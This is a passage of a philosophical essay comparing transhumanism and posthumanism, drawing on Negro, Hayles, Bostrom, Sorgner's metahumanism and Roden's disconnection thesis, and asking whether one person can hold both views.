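The Vatican's International Theological Commission separates the two by how much they value human beings. It describes transhumanism as "distinctly anthropocentric", because transhumanists trust technology too much and want to increase the powers of individual humans. Posthumanists in the strict sense reject this anthropocentrism, treat the boundary between humans and machines as completely fluid, and deny that there is a human form worth preserving. The Commission traces their view to "a radical devaluation of the human". Its own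 position is a "situated anthropocentrism", a phrase it takes from Pope Francis. On this view, humans have a unique and central value but cannot live or understand their lives without other creatures.

Negro seeks a middle position between treating the movements as unrelated and treating them as branches of one school. He compares them to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately because both benefited from flying. In his view, both movements developed in response to the collapse of the belief that humans are perfect and central, which he illustrates with three blows to human pride. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin that humans are one animal among others, and Freud that people do not control their own minds. Transhumanists learned mostly from Copernicus and Darwin that humans are unfinished and that science can bring progress. Posthumanists learned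 mostly from Darwin and Freud that humans are not special and that their reason is unreliable.

The comparison explains why two groups with such different backgrounds both write about cyborgs and posthumans. It also allows for the movements' distant common ancestor, the Enlightenment, since birds and bats share an ancestor too. But in convergent evolution neither group gets its wings from the other, whereas ideas did pass between these movements. Hayles wrote her book in reaction to Moravec's plan for moving minds into computers, and Negro himself mentions a history of posthumanism that lists Bostrom among the influences on its philosophical branch. The two movements began separately but have argued with each other for much of their history.

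### The usual criteria

The table combines the contrasts these writers draw. The last row also relies on an introductory note by Sorgner, which BioEdge's *New journal to explore what comes after Humanity 1.0* summarises.

| Criterion | Transhumanism | Posthumanism |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to humanism | Extends it | Rejects its picture of the human |
| Anthropocentrism | Keeps it, according to most critics | Rejects it |
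| The body | Something to improve and perhaps replace | Part of what makes a mind the mind it is |
| Technology | The means of exceeding human limits | Something that has always been part of being human |
| Meaning of "posthuman" | A being with capacities far beyond ours | A way of understanding ourselves |
| Intellectual ancestry | The Enlightenment, Darwin, John Stuart Mill, analytic ethics | Continental philosophy, feminism, literary and cultural theory |

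### Who gains from each account

Posthumanists have the most to gain from a sharp line between the two movements. Negro observes that the people who call the movements unrelated are usually posthumanists who want to distance themselves from transhumanism. If the public accepts the distinction, posthumanist scholars are less likely to be blamed for the ambitions of billionaires who hope to live for ever, and Gieryn would call this protecting their independence.

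Ferrando also tries to widen the scope of posthumanism, concluding that it is the more comprehensive standpoint for thinking about possible futures, a subject transhumanists regard as their own. This argument is awkward because Ferrando writes in the same essay that posthumanism uses no "frontal dualism or antithesis", yet argues for it largely by contrasting it with transhumanism.

Like Tyndall, both movements also describe themselves differently to different opponents, and as in his case, none of the descriptions has to be false. Haraway, arguing against humanists, stressed that technology had blurred the boundary between people and machines, while Ferrando plays technology down when arguing against transhumanists. Transhumanists present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment to critics who call them inhuman, but they can tell critics who call them human-centred that they expect machines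 to surpass us.

Transhumanists would also gain from controlling the word "posthuman". In an early version of *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) complains about writers who suggest that people could become posthuman by changing how they think of themselves. He calls this "a confusion or corruption of the original meaning of the term" and says that becoming posthuman requires radical changes to brains and bodies. He is clearly trying to monopolize the term, and his appeal to an original meaning is weak, because by 1977 Hassan was already using "posthumanism" for what Ranisch and Sorgner quote him as calling "the end of a particular image of us".

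Bostrom also draws boundaries within the transhumanist movement. FM-2030 had listed signs that someone was becoming posthuman, including plastic surgery, androgyny, constant travel and a lack of religious belief. Bostrom calls the list dubious and says that a transhumanist can keep most traditional values. This makes the movement more attractive to people with conventional lives. It is also a sensible correction, because plastic surgery does not help anyone live to 300.

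The International Theological Commission benefits from placing Christianity between two opposite errors, expecting too much of human power and valuing humans too little. Ranisch and Sorgner benefit if scholars can work on both sides of the line, because they propose "posthuman studies" as the name of a field that covers both movements. In 2017 Sorgner founded *The Journal of Posthuman Studies* with Hughes and another colleague. These interests help explain why the accounts differ, but the criteria can only be tested on difficult cases.

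### Synthetic minds and anthropocentrism

Bostrom writes in the FAQ that posthumans could be "completely synthetic artificial intelligences". Such a machine need not have a human body or childhood, or any memory of having been human, so it is a strange goal for a movement that supposedly puts humans at the centre. Negro quotes the FAQ's prediction that superintelligence will "deal a heavy blow" to anthropocentric worldviews. He concludes that transhumanists are much more ambiguous about anthropocentrism than critics admit.

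He is partly right, but anthropocentrism can mean the belief that humans are the most capable beings or the belief that they matter most, and a superintelligent machine would refute only the first. People might then decide that the machine matters more than they do because it is more intelligent. They would no longer put humans first, but they would still rank beings by intelligence, and a pig on a factory farm would be no better off. Posthumanists object to ranking beings this way as well as to putting humans first.

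Negro also mentions "uplifted" animals, whose abilities technology would raise to a human level, as possible posthumans. He takes this as a sign that transhumanists are open to other species. Wolfe's objection to rights that depend on thinking like a human applies here too. But other transhumanists base moral status on sentience and self-awareness instead of on being human, which brings them closer to the posthumanist position. Anthropocentrism therefore separates posthumanists from some transhumanists but not all.

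In a footnote, the International Theological Commission concedes that some versions of transhumanism come close to merging with posthumanism, and cites the "posthuman ideal" in Bostrom's FAQ. The citation seems to confuse the two senses of "posthuman". Bostrom's ideal is a being with far greater capacities, which most posthumanists do not want. The FAQ's passage on synthetic minds would have supported the Commission's point better, because a machine with no human past need not keep anything of the human form that the theologians want to protect.

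### What Hayles wrote about pattern and body

Negro thinks the movements also overlap in their views of the body. He writes that some posthumanists, "starting with Katherine Hayles", have argued that patterns of information are more essential than any material form, that having a human body is an accident of history, and that the body is only a prosthesis. He takes this from a chapter by Tirosh-Samuelson. If this were correct, Hayles, the best-known posthumanist critic of mind uploading, would have accepted the main premise of uploading.

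The ideas do appear near the start of *How We Became Posthuman*, where Hayles lists four assumptions of what she calls "the posthuman view":

1. The pattern of information matters more than the material that carries it, so our biological bodies are an accident of history.
2. Consciousness is a minor part of what goes on in us, although Western thinkers have treated it as the whole person.
3. The body is the first prosthesis we learn to use, so replacing parts of it continues something that began before birth.
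4. Human beings can be joined seamlessly to intelligent machines.

Hayles is describing a view she found in many places, and she offers her list as suggestive rather than prescriptive. Her nightmare, she writes, is a culture of posthumans who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories". In her conclusion she writes that "human being is first of all embodied being" and that there is a limit to how seamlessly people and machines can be joined, because the human body carries an evolutionary history that machines do not share. She therefore rejects the first and fourth assumptions and fears what people will do with the third. She is much more sympathetic to the second, since she hopes people will stop imagining that a conscious will is in full control.

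Negro's attribution is therefore wrong, though the mistake is easy to make because Hayles uses "posthuman" both for the view she criticises and for the better version she hopes will replace it. Ranisch and Sorgner read her correctly, as does *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, an essay on her work. In *My Mother Was a Computer*, Hayles confirmed that she was still committed to embodiment, though she wanted to think about it in a less binary way.

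Without Hayles, Negro's case for an overlap depends mainly on transhumanists conceding that an upload would need a robotic or simulated body. Transhumanists who concede this still treat the living body as replaceable, and Bostrom's FAQ even suggests that some posthumans may prefer to "jettison their bodies altogether".

A better reason to doubt the criterion is that many forms of enhancement have nothing to do with uploading. Someone who wants a drug against ageing can agree with Hayles that a mind depends on a living body, and may want the drug for that reason. The criterion of the body separates posthumanists only from the transhumanists who want to become software.

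Hayles also writes that people become posthuman "because they think they are posthuman", the usage Bostrom calls a corruption. But here the two are only using the word in different senses.

### Sorgner's metahumanism

Sorgner came to his position between the two movements through a dispute about Nietzsche. Nietzsche's "overhuman" is a person who gives up inherited Christian values and creates new ones. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom had seen only surface similarities between the overhuman and the transhumanist posthuman, and thought the movement had at least as much in common with Mill. Habermas, by contrast, associated transhumanism with Nietzschean fantasies of breeding better people. Whether transhumanism is linked to Mill or Nietzsche affects its reputation, because people associate Mill with individual liberty, while Nietzsche reminds many readers, especially in Germany, of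 the Nazis' use of his name.

In 2009 Sorgner published an article that accepted the link with Nietzsche and defended it. In *Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, a magazine interview with Manzocco, he agreed with Habermas that transhumanists support a liberal form of eugenics but said he thought central parts of it were morally justified. He argues that parents who modify their children's genes are doing something comparable to educating them. Many transhumanists, Nietzsche scholars and ethicists replied, and a collection of the main articles appeared in 2017.

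Two years after the first article, Sorgner and the artist Jaime del Val published a manifesto for what they called metahumanism. The Greek *meta* can mean "beyond" or "in between", and they wanted a position beyond humanism and between transhumanism and critical posthumanism. Like posthumanists, they question free will, autonomy and the idea that reason makes humans superior, and they see a body as a set of changing relations instead of a fixed form. But Sorgner calls his own version Nietzschean transhumanism, and he wants people to be free to change their bodies and their children's genes.

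Sorgner separates "silicon-based" transhumanists, who hope to upload minds, from "carbon-based" ones, who expect posthumans to be living organisms. He belongs to the carbon-based group and thinks there is no sound reason to believe a silicon machine could be conscious. He also says people have always been cyborgs, because parents upgrade their children by teaching them language. Posthumanists say much the same about technology, so they don't differ from Sorgner on this row of the table either.

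Sorgner now rejects the claim that transhumanism is only "hyper-humanism" and says it rests on a simple-minded view of the movement. He and Ranisch had used the term in their introduction, though only as one way of seeing the contrast with posthumanism. His own position is good evidence for his later view, since he supports enhancement without accepting the humanist picture of a mind that owns a body.

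Metahumanism has its own difficulty, because Sorgner doubts that individuals are autonomous but defends everyone's right to live by their own idea of a good life, free from interference. If nobody is autonomous, it is unclear what the right protects. He could answer that interference makes people's lives worse even if their wishes come partly from their genes, parents and culture. That would justify the freedom he wants, but the right would then depend on how interference affects people's lives. If a ban on some enhancement clearly made lives better, he would have no further reason to oppose it.

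### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden shares the singularity theorists' interest in a break between humans and their successors, but he does not assume that the successors would be better. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), he defines speculative posthumanism as the view that "wide descendants" of present humans could cease to be human because of a history of technical alteration. Wide descendants include machines that people build as well as children they have. Roden writes "alteration" instead of "enhancement" because "alteration" does not imply that a change is good or bad.

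In *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013), he argues that Vinge's idea of an intelligence explosion is philosophically important because it makes us ask what the "human" in "posthuman" refers to. One answer would be a human essence that posthumans lack, but nobody has found one that everyone accepts. Roden's answer uses what he calls the Wide Human, the whole system of people and of the tools, institutions and other things that depend on the functions they serve for people. His disconnection thesis says that something is posthuman if and only if:

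1. it, or something from which it descends in the wide sense, originated in the Wide Human; and
2. it now acts as an agent outside the Wide Human.

Roden adds that this independence must come from a technical change in its powers that lets it acquire purposes humans did not set. A hermit who walks into the forest is not posthuman, because technology has not changed his powers in this way. A factory robot is not posthuman either. In *Disconnection at the limit*, Roden (2018) writes that an artefact remains a "wide human" as long as its existence depends on its human-related functions. But robots would be posthuman if they began to build and repair themselves for purposes of their own and nobody had any use for them.

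This definition doesn't assume that humans share an essence. We can say that someone has left a country without naming a quality that all its citizens share, and Roden treats leaving the human system similarly. The definition also doesn't depend on an ideal of what humans should become. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2014 book, *Posthuman Life*, points out that transhumanism includes the ethical claim that enhancement would be good, whereas speculative posthumanism claims only that posthumans could exist, so someone could accept Roden's view and still campaign to prevent them.

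Roden thinks that both sides of the enhancement debate picture posthumans as improved or damaged versions of ourselves. The Kurzweil Library's *How Human Will Posthumans Be?* summarises him as charging that the debate "projects a human face onto an empty screen". This is a good criticism of anyone who describes posthuman life in confident detail. It applies less to predictions about modest enhancements, since we can predict fairly well that a person with a healthier heart will still want to see her grandchildren.

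The main objection to the disconnection thesis is that it is hard to say where the Wide Human ends. Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures* raises the underlying problem that people are inseparable from the technology and history around them. Suppose an AI system earns money by trading, chooses its own goals, rents computers and pays people to maintain them. It acts for its own purposes, but it would stop within days if people cut off its electricity. If that dependence keeps it inside the Wide Human, hardly anything could ever leave. Depending on something also doesn't mean serving its purposes, as humans depend on plants for oxygen but don't exist to serve them. If the dependence doesn't matter, the system has disconnected without an obvious break, while still doing business with humans every day.

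Roden can reply that a vague border still leaves clear cases on each side, as dusk does between day and night. This reply saves the definition, but it also means that disconnection could happen gradually over a century, so the thesis does not support the idea of a sudden discontinuity.

The definition also depends on what counts as an agent, and Roden accepts that we cannot settle this by analysing concepts alone. A computer worm, for example, might keep copying itself for years after everyone had lost interest in it. If it counts as an agent, something this simple may already be close to posthuman. If it doesn't, we need to know what it lacks before we can apply the thesis to more capable machines.

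### One word for different beings

The three definitions of "posthuman" pick out different beings.

| Being | Far exceeds present human capacities | Understands itself as embodied and dependent | Has disconnected from the Wide Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man of 170 in perfect health who works in a bank | Yes | Only if he thinks of himself that way | No |
| An unenhanced woman who sees her mind as partly made by tools and other people | No | Yes | No |
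| A superintelligent AI that exists only to serve a company | Yes | Only if it understands itself that way | No |
| Simple robots that copy themselves in the wild and serve nobody | No | No | Yes, if they are agents |

Of the six criteria, only the meaning of "posthuman" sorts these cases cleanly, and it does so by definition. Intellectual ancestry is a good guide to what people have read, but someone who takes their vocabulary from Foucault can still want to extend their life by centuries. The other criteria describe what is typical of each movement, so they are useful for comparing Kurzweil with Braidotti but much less useful for classifying Sorgner.

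### Whether one person can hold both views

Negro argues that the movements are compatible because one being could be posthuman in both senses. An enhanced person who understood herself as embodied and mixed with other things would qualify. This is true, but it shows only that the definitions are compatible. A soldier can be a good neighbour by a pacifist's standards, and that doesn't reconcile militarism with pacifism. To judge whether the movements are compatible, we need to compare what each believes.

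Transhumanists want to exceed biological limits, and posthumanists deny that humans are separate, sovereign and superior. A person can hold both views without contradiction. For example, she might think that her mind depends on her body, her friends, her gut bacteria and her phone, and that humans matter no more than other animals that can suffer. She could still want a drug that slows ageing, and want it to be available to everyone else.

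A posthumanist can think that another healthy century would be better for her without thinking that it would make her worth more than her neighbour or her dog. Posthumanists already make this kind of judgement when they say a cow is better off in a field than in a crate. This answers an objection they might raise, that calling the longer life an improvement brings back the old ranking.

She would have to give up the common transhumanist beliefs that greater intelligence gives a being greater worth and that her body is only a container for a pattern. She would also need to rethink autonomy, on which Bostrom's FAQ places "a high value". If autonomy there means that people form their wishes independently of others, she must reject that kind of autonomy. She can still support a rule that nobody may force enhancement on people or forbid it without a strong reason, because such a rule can protect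 people who depend on one another.

She would also have to disagree with those posthumanists who, Negro reports, oppose enhancement because they think it preserves human-centred humanism. Their suspicion is reasonable when the aim is to dominate nature or escape the body, but it doesn't apply to a dementia treatment that also lets healthy people remember more.

The two views will still conflict for her when money is short. A government might have to choose between funding research on ageing and protecting a forest, and a typical transhumanist and a typical posthumanist would probably choose differently. She can give weight to both, since neither view implies that only one of them counts. One person can therefore consistently be both a transhumanist and a posthumanist, provided she wants greater capacities for the good they do and not as proof of a higher rank.
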